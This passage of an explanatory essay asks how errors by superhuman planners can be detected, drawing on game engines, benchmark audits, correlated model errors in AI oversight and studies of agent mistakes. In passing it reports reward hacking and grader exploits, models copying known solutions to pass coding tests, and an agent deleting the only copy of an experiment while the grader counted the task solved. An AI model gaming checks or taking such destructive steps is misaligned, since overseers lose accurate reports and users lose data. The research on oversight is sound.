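Some planning tasks do have a nearly undisputed result. A proof checker is a program that accepts a mathematical proof only if every step follows from the rules, so a persuasive but invalid proof fails, much as a reckless attack loses a chess game. Bowkis and colleagues call proofs and code for experiments "crisp" tasks, meaning that experts can verify success and reliably agree on it. The pattern from games should carry over better to these tasks than to policy or strategy. But a proof checker can't determine whether the theorem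 was the right one to prove.

Good tests can also come fairly close to a clear win signal. Thaman made the test environments harder to exploit by limiting which files the agents could read, protecting the grading code and verifying each step. The average exploit rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the share of tasks completed stayed about the same (83.2% to 82.8%). This is good evidence that much reward hacking comes from careless grading that developers could fix. But Thaman expects diminishing returns as models find subtler exploits, and the method requires someone to know what a correct result looks like, so it doesn't help when the answer key is wrong.

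Real outcomes can eventually substitute in part for a win signal. Bowkis and colleagues note that in most fields later research or events often expose mistakes that reviewers missed. For example, nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light waves travelled through a medium, until an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory in 1905 led physicists to abandon the idea. Learning from outcomes works best when tests are quick and failures do little harm. Developers can't run a billion trials of a planner if each trial takes two years to show whether ambulance crews will resign.

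A perfect signal is not enough by itself either. KataGo learned from undisputed game results but still misjudged rings of stones, probably because self-play seldom produced them. Similarly, a planner trained with a flawless grader could not gain by fooling it, but could still be badly wrong about situations that its training tasks left out.

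## Planning without a perfect-play reference

A chess player who suspects that a move was a mistake can set up the position again and try another. An engine can play hundreds of games from that position, half starting with each move. A city that closes two of its ten ambulance stations can't go back, keep them open, and compare the following year under each choice.

### Regret

In decision theory, the regret of a choice is the gap in value between the best available plan and the chosen one:

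regret = max E[V(a)] − E[V(chosen plan)]

a ranges over the available plans, V is a plan's value by a stated standard, and E is the average over all information unavailable to the planner when it chose. In chess, a sound move has a regret of 0, and an error has a regret of ½ or 1.

The value of a plan doesn't come in such clear steps. Some small change would improve almost any plan, so almost every plan has a little regret, and reviewers have to decide how much counts as an error. Whether premise 1, that errors are rare, is true of a planner can depend on the threshold they choose.

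Even with an agreed threshold, reviewers can seldom calculate regret, because they have no full list of the alternatives. A city that must close two of its ten stations can choose them in 45 ways. If it also picks two roadside posts from 50 possible sites, it has 55,125 possible plans. A computer could score all of those, given a good enough simulation, but the list still leaves out ideas such as sharing crews with a neighbouring city, and the best plan may be one that nobody has thought of.

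The city also carries out its plan only once, and the result may come years later and depend partly on luck. Suppose plan A has a 70% chance of success and plan B has 60%, and the planner picks B. If a success is worth 1 and a failure 0, the regret is 0.1. But B will probably succeed, and then the city will have no sign that choosing it was a mistake. Even if the city could try each plan once, A would do better in only 28% of cases, B would do better in 18%, and the two would have the same result in the other 54%. An 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard would require about 350 trials of each plan.

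A reviewer can sometimes put a lower bound on regret without knowing the best plan. If another available plan is better than the planner's by 0.1, the regret is at least 0.1. Finding a better plan can therefore prove that the planner made an error, but failing to find one doesn't prove that it made none.

Instead of regret, reviewers can use expert judgement, the plan's actual results, checks on the parts with definite answers, or agreement between several models.

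### Expert judgement

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was about controlling the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when the data fed to a certain type of prediction model has changed. For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model credit, and extra computing power for experiments. The papers' authors, who were unusually well placed to judge, then reviewed the agents' work as they would a conference submission.

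The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, fixed faults in their computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. But the authors rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents' worst mistakes were in deciding what to try and when to give up. They began with hypotheses much like the authors' early ideas, then dropped the most ambitious ones after weak tests on small datasets. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other tried a few signals from inside the prediction model and, when those failed, concluded that no such signal would work. The reviewer called this conclusion "a huge leap". When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol, they saw nearly all the same failures.

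The authors had spent months on these questions, so they could compare the agents' choices with at least one better plan, their own. This comparison is about as close as expert judgement gets to measuring regret. But the study is small, covering only two papers. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the work, and they may have preferred their own approach.

Before the experiment, Kirgis and colleagues asked their collaborators to predict what would go wrong. Ten of 12 correctly expected the agents to take shortcuts that a skilled researcher wouldn't. But nine of 11 expected the agents to get stuck on engineering errors they couldn't resolve, which didn't happen. A reviewer who relied on these predictions would have spent part of the time checking the engineering, which was the agents' strongest work.

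Ordinary expert review is less reliable. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, and the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions to accept or reject. If each paper has one correct verdict, one committee was wrong every time they disagreed. Their average error rate was therefore at least about one in eight, and higher if they sometimes made the same mistake.

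Expert judgement worked in the agents' case partly because the experts were better at research than the agents. An expert who disagrees with a superhuman planner may be wrong, like a chess player who rejects good advice because it looks strange.

An AI reviewer might follow such a planner better, but someone would have to show that the reviewer was accurate. The agents' AI reviewer rejected every draft, often for the same reasons as the human experts. Kirgis and colleagues point out that because both papers deserved rejection, a reviewer that rejects every paper regardless of quality would have looked just as accurate.

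### Observed outcomes

Outcomes are most useful for judging forecasts. A forecast usually has no effect on the event, so any number of forecasters can predict the same event and compare their results. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked three language models 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus whose answers were already known. The models were GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, both from 2024, and an unspecified version of Claude Sonnet.

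Spiro scored them by the average of (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. The models scored between 0.161 and 0.183, and the combined forecast of the site's human users scored 0.084. The human forecast was more accurate, so we know the models could have done better.

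Checking a model's probabilities against outcomes only works over many questions. If a model gives an event a 70% chance and it doesn't happen, that one result can't show whether 70% was too high. A model may also have learned the answers to old questions in training. Spiro flagged 27.1% of the questions as likely cases of this because all three models were right and nearly certain.

A plan's outcome provides even less information. If response times hold steady after the two stations close, the city learns that the plan was tolerable but not whether a different plan would have cut those times by a minute.

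### Checking the parts that have answers

Reviewers can check the parts of a plan that have definite answers, such as its budget or software, but a plan can pass every check and still be a bad idea. The checks can also contain mistakes, even when AI developers have examined them closely.

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 coding tasks taken from real software projects. A model reads a description of a problem and changes the code, and hidden tests then check the change. Three experts reviewed each task before OpenAI released the set in 2024. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that engineers audited 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, about 82 tasks, or 16% of the full set.

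In one task, the tests required a function called `get_annotation`, a name that wasn't in the description, so a model could fix the problem correctly and still fail for choosing another name. In another task, the tests covered three faults, only one of which was in the description.

The tests can also make models look better than they are. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the description alone. On one, the model's reasoning showed that it remembered the release notes for the finished software.

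OpenAI recommended a newer set, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026 after auditing it too. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, AI agents and a researcher found 27.4% of the set's 731 tasks to be broken, while software engineers found 34.1%. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an independent audit, puts the share of unsolvable tasks at 15% to 24%. The audits define faulty tasks differently, but reviewers also disagree about which tasks are faulty, so a test's measured error rate depends on who checks it.

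The best models pass 80.3% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro. If 30% of the tasks are broken, those models must pass at least a third of the broken ones. Some of the tests accept incomplete fixes. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

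Mathematics has the same problem. The research group Epoch AI maintains FrontierMath, a set of very difficult problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected version followed in June, and *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* states that the update addressed errors in 42% of the problems.

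Correcting the errors in FrontierMath raised models' scores but left their rankings broadly similar, according to backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which reposts Epoch's announcement. A faulty answer key can therefore still show which of two models is better while giving a poor estimate of how often either one errs, which is the information Premise 1 requires.

Errors in answer keys matter more as models improve. Suppose 5% of the answers in a key are wrong, and a model's wrong answers never happen to match them. A model that gets 30% of questions wrong will appear to get 33.5% wrong, and about one in ten of its apparent errors will be mistakes in the key. A model that gets 1% wrong will appear to get about 6% wrong, and 83% of its apparent errors will be mistakes in the key. A key written by people can't measure the error rate of a planner that makes far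 fewer mistakes than they do.

### Agreement between models

A reviewer with no answer key could put the same question to several models and trust the answer if they agree. Their agreement is weaker evidence if they tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose three models are each wrong on 10% of questions. If their errors are independent, all three will be wrong on 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. If they are all wrong on the same questions, that figure is 10%, and asking the second and third models doesn't help the reviewer catch the first one's errors.

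Researchers often describe the cases in between with a correlation. They score each model 1 for each wrong answer and 0 for each right one, then calculate the correlation between two models' scores. The example below shows how a correlation of 0.56 would affect the three models.

| Correlation between each pair of models | Two given models both wrong | All three wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None (fully independent) | 1% | 0.1% |
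| 0.56 | 6.0% | 2.1% to 6.0% |
| 1 | 10% | 10% |

The middle row gives a range because the figures for pairs don't determine the figure for all three. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves this in general and shows that it matters in practice. On 330 competition mathematics problems, all 67 models tested were wrong on 17 (5.2%), while a statistical model that used the correlation between every pair predicted only 2.3%. Some of the 17 could be mistakes in the answer key, which would make every model look wrong.

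Accuracy complicates the measurement, because two good models will agree often just by being right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, start from a measure called error consistency, which corrects for this:

k = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Two models "agree" on a question when both are right or both are wrong. Two independent models with 90% accuracy would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of questions. If they agree on 91%, then k = (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.5. Goel and colleagues refine the measure by counting two different wrong answers as a disagreement and by using the probability each model gives to each answer.

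One study found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. The researchers also had nine open-weight models from 2024 grade other models' answers without an answer key, and the graders favoured models similar to themselves. For instance, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the Llama model answered 51% correctly and Qwen2.5-7B 41%.

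*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, including Llama models from 2024, the answers matched 60% of the time, compared with 33% if models picked wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. More accurate models matched more often, even when they came from different companies. One pair from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, matched on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong.

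Random picking is a low baseline, however, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. If 80% of wrong answers to a question go to one option and 10% to each of two others, two models that err independently will still give the same wrong answer 66% of the time. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) therefore compares how often each pair's wrong answers match with how often other models' wrong answers match on the same question. This correction helps explain why models match, but a reviewer who relies on their agreement will still be misled when they agree on a tempting wrong answer.

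Newer models also share errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to judge which of two responses was better. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, and the average correlation between their errors was 0.56. With n judges and an average correlation ρ, the number of independent judges that would provide as much information is roughly

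n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

For these three, that is 3/2.12, or about 1.4 judges.

Faulty labels could account for much of this. Suppose two judges each err independently on 4% of the pairs, and 5% of the labels are wrong. Each judge will appear to be 91.4% accurate, and their apparent errors will have a correlation of about 0.51, because both will usually disagree with a wrong label. Hossain and colleagues found that randomly flipping up to 10% of the labels barely changed the correlation among ten weaker judges. But those judges were right only about 63% of the time, so wrong labels would have made up a much smaller share of their apparent errors.

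*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports that small models tended to misestimate the same quantities in the same direction. Bad labels weren't the main cause in this study, since removing the 5.5% of questions with suspect answers changed the models' average error on a question by only about 5%.

In Spiro's forecasting study, the average correlation between the three models' errors was 0.77. This is not directly comparable with 0.56, because Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, so any two models' errors contain the same outcome. Suppose half of a set of events happen, and two models pick probabilities at random, independently of the outcomes and of each other, with an average of 50% and a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Their errors will still have a correlation of 0.86. All three models in the study overestimated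 how often events would happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is better evidence of a shared fault.

Shared errors can make a majority vote worse than a single good model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority answer of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best model. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but the vote often went to a wrong answer that several models shared.

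Using more varied models helps somewhat. When Hossain and colleagues combined six leading models with five weaker ones, the group was worth about 3.8 independent judges, compared with 1.9 for the six alone. But its majority vote was slightly less accurate than a majority vote of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 (91.5% against 93.3%), because the weaker judges added their own mistakes. Variety also can't remove an error that every model makes, and the ring attack on KataGo worked on engines from several developers.

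### How many errors go unnoticed

The number of known errors depends on how good reviewers are at finding them:

known errors = decisions × error rate × share of errors found

Without a perfect-play reference, nobody knows what share of a planner's errors reviewers find, so the number they find doesn't establish its error rate. Suppose reviewers have found five errors in 1,000 decisions. The planner errs on 1% of decisions if they find half of all errors, but on 25% if they find only one in 50.

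Two reviewers can try to estimate this share from how much their findings overlap. If each finds 20 errors and 16 of these are the same, the standard estimate is 20 × 20 / 16 = 25 errors, which would mean that together they missed only one. But this assumes that the reviewers work independently and that every error is equally easy to find. If the plan contains another 75 errors that neither reviewer can recognise, the overlap and the estimate will not change. AI reviewers with the same blind spots would therefore underestimate the number of errors.

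A reviewer can also plant known errors in a plan and see how many others find. This gives a fair estimate only if the planted errors are as hard to spot as the planner's own, and someone has to understand an error to plant it.

Estimates of error rates can be far off. ValueTheMarkets' *Epoch AI Revises FrontierMath Benchmark After Identifying Errors* reports that earlier estimates for FrontierMath ranged from 7% to 10%, but Epoch went on to correct 42% of the problems. The errors of the best awari programs likewise went unseen until Romein and Bal solved the game.

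For premise 1, a low count of known errors is therefore only weak evidence that a planner seldom errs. It is evidence against frequent, obvious errors, since reviewers would have noticed those. It provides little evidence about errors that reviewers can't recognise, and a planner that is better than its reviewers could make many of these.

In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. The blogger thezvi reports in *New Math from OpenAI* that three had already been withdrawn, all from the group without machine-checked proofs. That is about 0.4%, but it isn't yet an error rate because, as Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* notes, mathematicians still need to assess the results. The number of known errors in the manuscripts without machine-checked proofs will depend on how many mathematicians read them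 and how carefully.

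## Planning without exhaustive self-play coverage

Self-play in chess or Go is far from exhaustive, even over millions of games, and the positions it misses aren't a random sample. Engines still seem to have a large advantage over planners in coverage because they can play themselves so many times.

### What millions of games leave out

AlphaZero played about 44 million games over roughly nine hours of chess training, according to *Reinforcement Learning and Life Cycle Assessment for a Circular Economy* (2025). Even at 200 positions per game, that is fewer than 9 billion positions. Claude Shannon estimated in 1950 that chess has about 10⁴³ positions, so training reached about one in 10³³. The problem is smaller than this fraction suggests, because most of those positions would never arise in a sensible game, and a network can often judge a new position by its resemblance to others. Gaps matter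 more when training leaves out whole kinds of position.

Suppose that a kind of position comes up in a share p of self-play games. The chance that it never comes up in n games is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e⁻ⁿᵖ

If a position has a one in ten million chance of arising in each self-play game, there is a 37% chance that it never arises in ten million games. Over 44 million games, that chance falls to about 1%.

However, the network may learn very little from a kind of position that appears only once or twice in training. Wu estimates that large, vulnerable rings occur in fewer than 0.1% of Go games, which could still mean up to 10,000 such games in every ten million. But if there are 1,024 types of ring, as in the earlier example, each type would appear in at most about ten of those games on average. So KataGo's training games probably included rings, but too few of each type for the network to learn much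 from them.

A kind of position with a p of one in ten million hardly affects an engine's results, but there could be a great many such kinds. In the next table, an engine trains on ten million games, and rare kinds of position together come up an average of 0.1 times per game. The rows differ only in the number of rare kinds.

| Number of rare kinds | Chance of each per game | Kinds never met in training | Later games with a kind never met |
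|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1 in 1 million | 0.005% | 0.0005% |
| 1 million | 1 in 10 million | 37% | 3.6% |
| 10 million | 1 in 100 million | 90% | 8.7% |

In the last row, a tester would almost never come across any particular gap, but nearly 9% of games run into at least one gap. Nobody knows which row is closest to real chess or Go, partly because it isn't clear how similar two positions must be to count as the same kind.

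### Why copies of one player see so little

*Learning to Play* (2026), a text on reinforcement learning in games, explains that AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor in Go, got its coverage from a very large number of games and from exploration within the search. Trudeau and Bowling (2023), in *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement*, found that this exploration is weak later in the game. Every self-play game starts from the same position, and the program varies its moves mainly near the start. In chess, AlphaZero picks each of its first 30 moves at random, favouring those the search visited most, then always plays the most-visited move. When Trudeau and Bowling counted the different positions AlphaZero reached at each stage of Connect Four, the curve bent sharply downwards at the tenth move, where the random choices stopped.

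The search further narrows the range of positions that self-play covers. *Search-contempt* (2025) gives an example from chess in which the network rates a position as good for White when it is good for Black. The usual search doesn't visit the slightly tricky position that leads there, so the misjudged position doesn't come up in self-play and training doesn't correct the mistake.

The two players in self-play also rate positions the same way, because one is a copy of the other. A loss can correct the rating of an overrated position only if the opponent can exploit the mistake. If both copies wrongly rate a ring of stones as safe, neither is likely to attack it, so the ring survives and the result appears to confirm the rating.

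Tseng and colleagues suspect that something like this caused the cyclic weakness, but they don't rule out a more general fault in deep learning. Gaps in coverage are unlikely to be the whole explanation, since KataGo still lost to new ring attacks after its developers added ring positions to its training.

### Starting from other positions

One remedy is to start some self-play games in the middle. Trudeau and Bowling's method, Go-Exploit, begins many of its games from positions chosen at random from an archive of earlier games or searches. It reached more distinct positions than AlphaZero, especially late in the game. Its games were also shorter, so it finished about twice as many for the same amount of training data. This gave it more independent results to learn from, since each finished game supplies only one.

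In 9×9 Go, four versions of Go-Exploit won 64% to 67% of their games against an AlphaZero program with the same amount of training. They also predicted the results of games that began from an empty board more accurately, with a mean squared error of 0.21 to 0.24. AlphaZero's error was 0.29, even though it had trained only on such games.

The benefit seems to fade as engines improve. In *Regret-Guided Search Control for Efficient Learning in AlphaZero*, Tsai, Chen and colleagues (2026) took a strong nine-by-nine Go engine, which won 69.3% of its games against a KataGo network of similar size, and trained it further in three ways.

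| Further training | Win rate against KataGo |
|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play | 70.2% |
| Go-Exploit | 69.2% |
| Restarts from misjudged positions | 78.2% |

Only the last gain is larger than the margin of error. A strong engine already handles most of the positions in its archive, so starting from a random one usually teaches it little. Tsai and colleagues' own method instead scores each position by how far the engine's estimates were from the final result:

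score = average of (estimate − result)² from that position to the end of the game

It then restarts more often from positions with high scores. In Go, the average score of the stored positions fell from 0.655 when they entered the archive to 0.296 when they left it, so the engine learned from its mistakes.

This method detects a mistake only when the result contradicts the estimate. If two copies both overrate a ring and leave it alone, the score will be low and the method will skip the position. KataGo has a similar limitation. It already varied the opening moves of its self-play games and sometimes branched off to try a different move, but those variations came largely from its own network, and the ring weakness survived.

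*Search-contempt* changes the search during self-play to favour positions the network misjudges, even when better moves are available. This should reach some positions that an ordinary search avoids, although the engine still has to detect that the network's evaluation is wrong.

### Training against other opponents

Another remedy is to train against a population of players with different strategies. Tseng and colleagues consider this approach promising and cite a program that reached grandmaster level in the video game StarCraft II.

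The evidence from chess is less encouraging. When Zahavy and colleagues trained their team of ten AlphaZero players, they tried several elaborate ways of matching players with opponents, but none gave a substantial gain over simpler methods, including ordinary self-play. They suggest this is because chess is transitive, meaning if A beats B and B beats C, A will usually beat C. In such a game, the strongest opponent is also the most useful to train against.

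The ring attack breaks this pattern. KataGo beats human amateurs, amateurs beat the attacker, and the attacker beats KataGo. Training against a population that included the attacker would teach KataGo something it had not learned from stronger copies of itself. But someone has to find the attacker first, and in the nine rounds of attack and defence that Tseng and colleagues ran, the attacks took 18 times as much computation as the defences.

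A third approach is to aim for an equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player could do better by changing only their own. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is for both players to choose at random, with equal chances for each option. A player who does this will break even on average against anyone, even an opponent who knows the strategy. In any two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, no opponent can exploit an exact equilibrium strategy.

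Programs based on this idea have beaten professional poker players. A related method also reached a high level in Stratego, a board game with hidden pieces whose tree of possible games is 10¹⁷⁵ times larger than Go's. Tseng and colleagues think that such methods might find the ring attack automatically and remove the weakness through training.

In games this large, however, the methods only approximate an equilibrium. Researchers usually estimate how much weakness remains by training an attacker, but a failed attack doesn't prove that a better one is impossible. The guarantee also requires two players with opposed interests, so it doesn't apply to a city and its ambulance crews, who could both gain from a better plan.

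### What planners have instead

An engine can generate unlimited experience through self-play because a board game has fixed rules, an exact simulator, a closed list of moves and an opponent that explores the same positions. Open-ended planning usually has none of these.

In the ambulance plan, for example, a program can simulate the journeys but can't calculate whether the crews will resign. A new law on rest breaks could change the rules after the plan has begun. Nobody can list everything a city might do about its ambulances, whereas a chess player typically has a few dozen legal moves. In self-play, an engine's opponent gets stronger as the engine improves, but emergency calls don't get harder as the city's planner improves, so developers have to create harder problems themselves.

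Planners that cannot cover their domain exhaustively through self-play use three main substitutes. The first is pretraining on text, which covers a much wider range of situations than any game, including wars and epidemics that nobody could stage for training. But text mostly records what people did and what followed, so it offers little evidence about the options they rejected. It also covers some subjects far more than others.

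The second substitute is synthetic tasks, which people or models write for training. Writers can produce thousands of variations on a known problem, but they can't deliberately include a problem that hasn't occurred to them. The third is simulated environments, such as a mock company or a copy of a software project, where an agent can act and see the results. Their designers decide which results are possible. If the crews in a simulated ambulance service never resign, an agent can train there for years of simulated time without learning that real crews might.

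### Language models on unfamiliar chessboards

Chess offers a way to test how much familiarity matters, because researchers can estimate which positions a language model has probably read about. Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, a study that first appeared in January 2026, tested models on three groups of 500 positions:

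- familiar positions, which had occurred at least 1,000 times in a database of games by strong players
- altered positions, which they reached by playing ten random moves for each side and which were absent from the database
- random positions, with both kings and up to ten other pieces per side on random squares

Each move was scored by its loss in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn, which is the drop in Stockfish 17.1's evaluation from before the move to after it. The loss was capped at 1,000, and illegal moves were given the full 1,000. The table shows the results for GPT-5, released in August 2025, at two levels of reasoning effort.

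| GPT-5 | Familiar | Altered | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illegal moves, minimal reasoning | 3.0% | 21.0% | 65.0% |
| Illegal moves, moderate reasoning | 0% | 0% | 12.4% |
| Average loss, minimal reasoning | 56 | 441 | 838 |
| Average loss, moderate reasoning | 9 | 70 | 287 |

In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash showed the same pattern at their lowest reasoning settings. Gemini's share of illegal moves rose from 0.2% on familiar positions to 51.6% on random ones, and Claude's rose from 2.2% to 72.0%. Claude's 72.0% is partly due to a length limit that cut off 40% of its replies to random positions. Excluding those replies, its rate was 54.3%.

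Progress between models was also uneven. From GPT-4o to GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, the average loss fell by 70% on familiar positions, 11% on altered ones and 6% on random ones.

The fall in move quality can't all be attributed to unfamiliarity, because the random positions may also be harder or punish mistakes more heavily. With two seconds per move, Leela Chess Zero, which learned by self-play, had an average loss of 4 centipawns in its best group and 54 in its worst, roughly a 14-fold difference. Its worst result was still far better than GPT-5's 287. Pleiss and colleagues had no human results for comparison and say that their design can't isolate the effect of familiarity.

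They regard the illegal moves as stronger evidence, since the rules of chess are the same in every position. But the player to move was in check in 54% of the random positions and 0.4% of the familiar ones. A player in check has to get out of it immediately, so fewer moves are legal. With moderate reasoning, GPT-5 made illegal moves in 21.9% of the random positions where it was in check and 0.9% of those where it wasn't, so about 97% of its illegal moves on random boards came from positions where it was in check.

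This resembles the clustering that premise 2 describes, and a person can state the rule in one sentence. But the failure involves one of the first rules a beginner learns. GPT-5 with moderate reasoning never made an illegal move in the other two groups, so a tester who used only those positions would have concluded that it knew the rules.

Companies have since released newer models, and the test didn't allow tools. An agent that could run a chess program would easily list the legal moves, but many planning problems have no equivalent program.

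### How often a planner would reach its blind spots

Most plans have no opponent looking for the planner's weaknesses. Suppose a blind spot affects one plan in 100,000. A city that makes ten plans a year would expect to encounter it once in 10,000 years, but an attacker who found it could exploit it repeatedly. For a schedule or a maintenance plan, a few blind spots this rare would be nearly harmless.

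A planner can lead itself into unfamiliar situations, because picking the highest-scoring plan favours plans that the planner overrates. Longer plans increase the risk. If each step has a 2% chance of leading to a situation unlike any in training, a 50-step plan has a 64% chance of reaching at least one.

A superhuman planner may face this problem more often than a mediocre one. When an engine develops a new style of play, its next training games include the positions that style leads to. But a planner's training text mostly describes the results of people's plans. If the planner's advantage comes from ideas that people haven't tried, its best plans will tend to lead to situations that nobody has written about. Developers could train it on the results of those plans, but only after someone had carried them out.

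The world also changes after training ends. The rules of chess have long been stable, so an engine can still use what it learned years later, whereas prices, laws and software can change within months. A situation that was rare in training may then become common, much as an attacker can make a rare position common in Go.

On the other hand, language models have general knowledge that engines lack. A person can explain the ring attack to a novice Go player in a few sentences, but KataGo can't use such an explanation and has to learn from examples. A language model could read a warning about its own weakness and take it into account. It can also reason about an unfamiliar case from principles learned elsewhere. Extra reasoning cut GPT-5's average loss by 65% even on the random chessboards, though by less than in the other two groups.

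Premise 2 is therefore partly right about planners. Their training will leave gaps, where they will probably err more often. But nothing in the evidence implies that the gaps are few or narrow. If a planner faces millions of kinds of situations that are each rare but together common, as in the last row of the first table, a reviewer could check for every known blind spot and still miss most of the errors.

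## What errors language-model agents have been found to make

Researchers have recorded thousands of mistakes by language-model agents on tasks such as repairing software and analysing biological data. These records make it possible to compare agents with game engines on how often they err, whether their errors cluster, and whether people can understand those errors.

The comparison is seriously limited because engine errors are those that remain after a program has become far better than any human, while most of the agents in these studies weren't superhuman at open-ended planning. Many of the agents' errors may therefore come from skills they had not yet learned. Without search, the early Leela network erred about 40 times as often on four-piece endings as the strong one, so a study of the early network alone would mostly have found errors that further training removed.

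### Mistakes over a whole task

*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,518 attempts at software repair, computer use and bioinformatics. The agents ran on models from six families, including Claude, GPT-5 and Gemini. Attempts averaged about 30 steps in software repair and computer use and 10 in bioinformatics, and the longest had 200.

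Under one definition, an agent's step is a mistake if the agent decided to change something, the decision was wrong given the evidence available at the time, and it led away from every path that could still solve the task. The third condition resembles the strict definition of an error in chess, but the second has no equivalent there because a chess player can see the whole board.

Two people independently looked for the first mistake in each attempt. They agreed on which step it was with a kappa of 0.73, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. A language model then sorted 6,967 mistakes from the software and computer-use attempts into 88 categories that the researchers had already drawn up and grouped into 10 families. Ten of the categories contained no mistakes.

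The most common category of mistake was a flawed high-level strategy, one that can't solve the task. That ranking is uncertain because two language models agreed only weakly on the exact category of a mistake (a kappa of 0.30), though they agreed better on its broader family (0.66). Faulty actions, such as invalid commands, made up 45.1% of all mistakes, and planning faults made up 24.0%. But about two-thirds of the faulty actions resulted from an earlier mistake. In 46% of the attempts that went wrong, the first mistake was in reasoning or planning.

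After a correct step, language-model agents got the next step wrong 3.0% of the time in software repair and 5.3% of the time in computer use. At 3% per step, a 28-step attempt has a 57% chance of containing at least one mistake.

After a wrong step, agents got the next step wrong 40.4% of the time in software repair and 58.1% of the time in computer use. These rates don't prove that one mistake causes another, because some attempts are harder than others. For example, if an agent errs on 1% of steps in 95% of its attempts and on half the steps in the rest, and steps within an attempt are independent, its error rate will be 2.3% after a correct step and 37% after a wrong one.

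Tracing mistakes to their source gives better evidence that they spread. The language model classified 58% of mistakes in the first third of an attempt as new rather than caused by earlier ones, compared with 39% in the last third. An engine is less prone to this problem because it re-evaluates the position before each move. An agent also relies on what it concluded earlier, so a false conclusion at step 5 can still affect step 50.

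Agents failed to solve the task in 69.5% of the attempts in which they made a mistake, and in 38.5% they never acknowledged their first mistake. When no error message appeared, they noticed that mistake in only about one attempt in seven.

Software agents recovered from their mistakes far more often than computer-use agents. Software agents overlooked their first mistake 76% of the time but still solved 72% of the tasks, because failing tests exposed faults they had missed. Computer-use agents usually noticed that something was wrong but solved only 19%. Rahman and colleagues attribute the gap to the quality of the feedback, although the tasks may also have differed in difficulty.

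About 43% of the failed attempts had no single turning point. In chess, under the strict definition of an error, a player who loses from a drawn position must have made at least one move that turned the draw into a loss, even if nobody can find it. But an agent can fail through a series of steps that were each reasonable, so a reviewer may search for a decisive error that doesn't exist.

Failures are also often hard to detect from the last step, which looked correct in 84.1% of failed software and computer-use attempts. Some successful attempts did damage that the score didn't reflect, as with reward hacking. One agent ran out of disk space and deleted a directory that held the only copy of a long-running experiment, yet the grader counted the task as solved.

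### Short-sighted first choices

An early mistake matters more if the agent can't recover from it. Wang, Wu and colleagues studied this in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (January 2026), using a setting with no uncertainty. Their agents answered questions by following links through a database of facts, and the database always contained a path to the answer.

An agent asked for the country where a film's director was born should go from the film to its director, then to the director's birthplace. A short-sighted agent might instead follow the film's own "country" link, because it seems closer to the question. The researchers built similar traps, in which the link with the best immediate score led to a worse result.

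The researchers compared four ways of choosing a link. The single-step method takes the link that looks best now. Beam search keeps several promising partial paths but ranks them by their scores so far. Lookahead simulates a short distance ahead before choosing. FLARE, the researchers' own method, runs a tree search, uses the results of simulated paths to revise its estimate of the first choice, and plans again after every step.

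| Measure | Single step | Beam search | Lookahead | FLARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Took the trap at the first step | 55.6% | 71.9% | 23.6% | 17.8% |
| Average step of the first error | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
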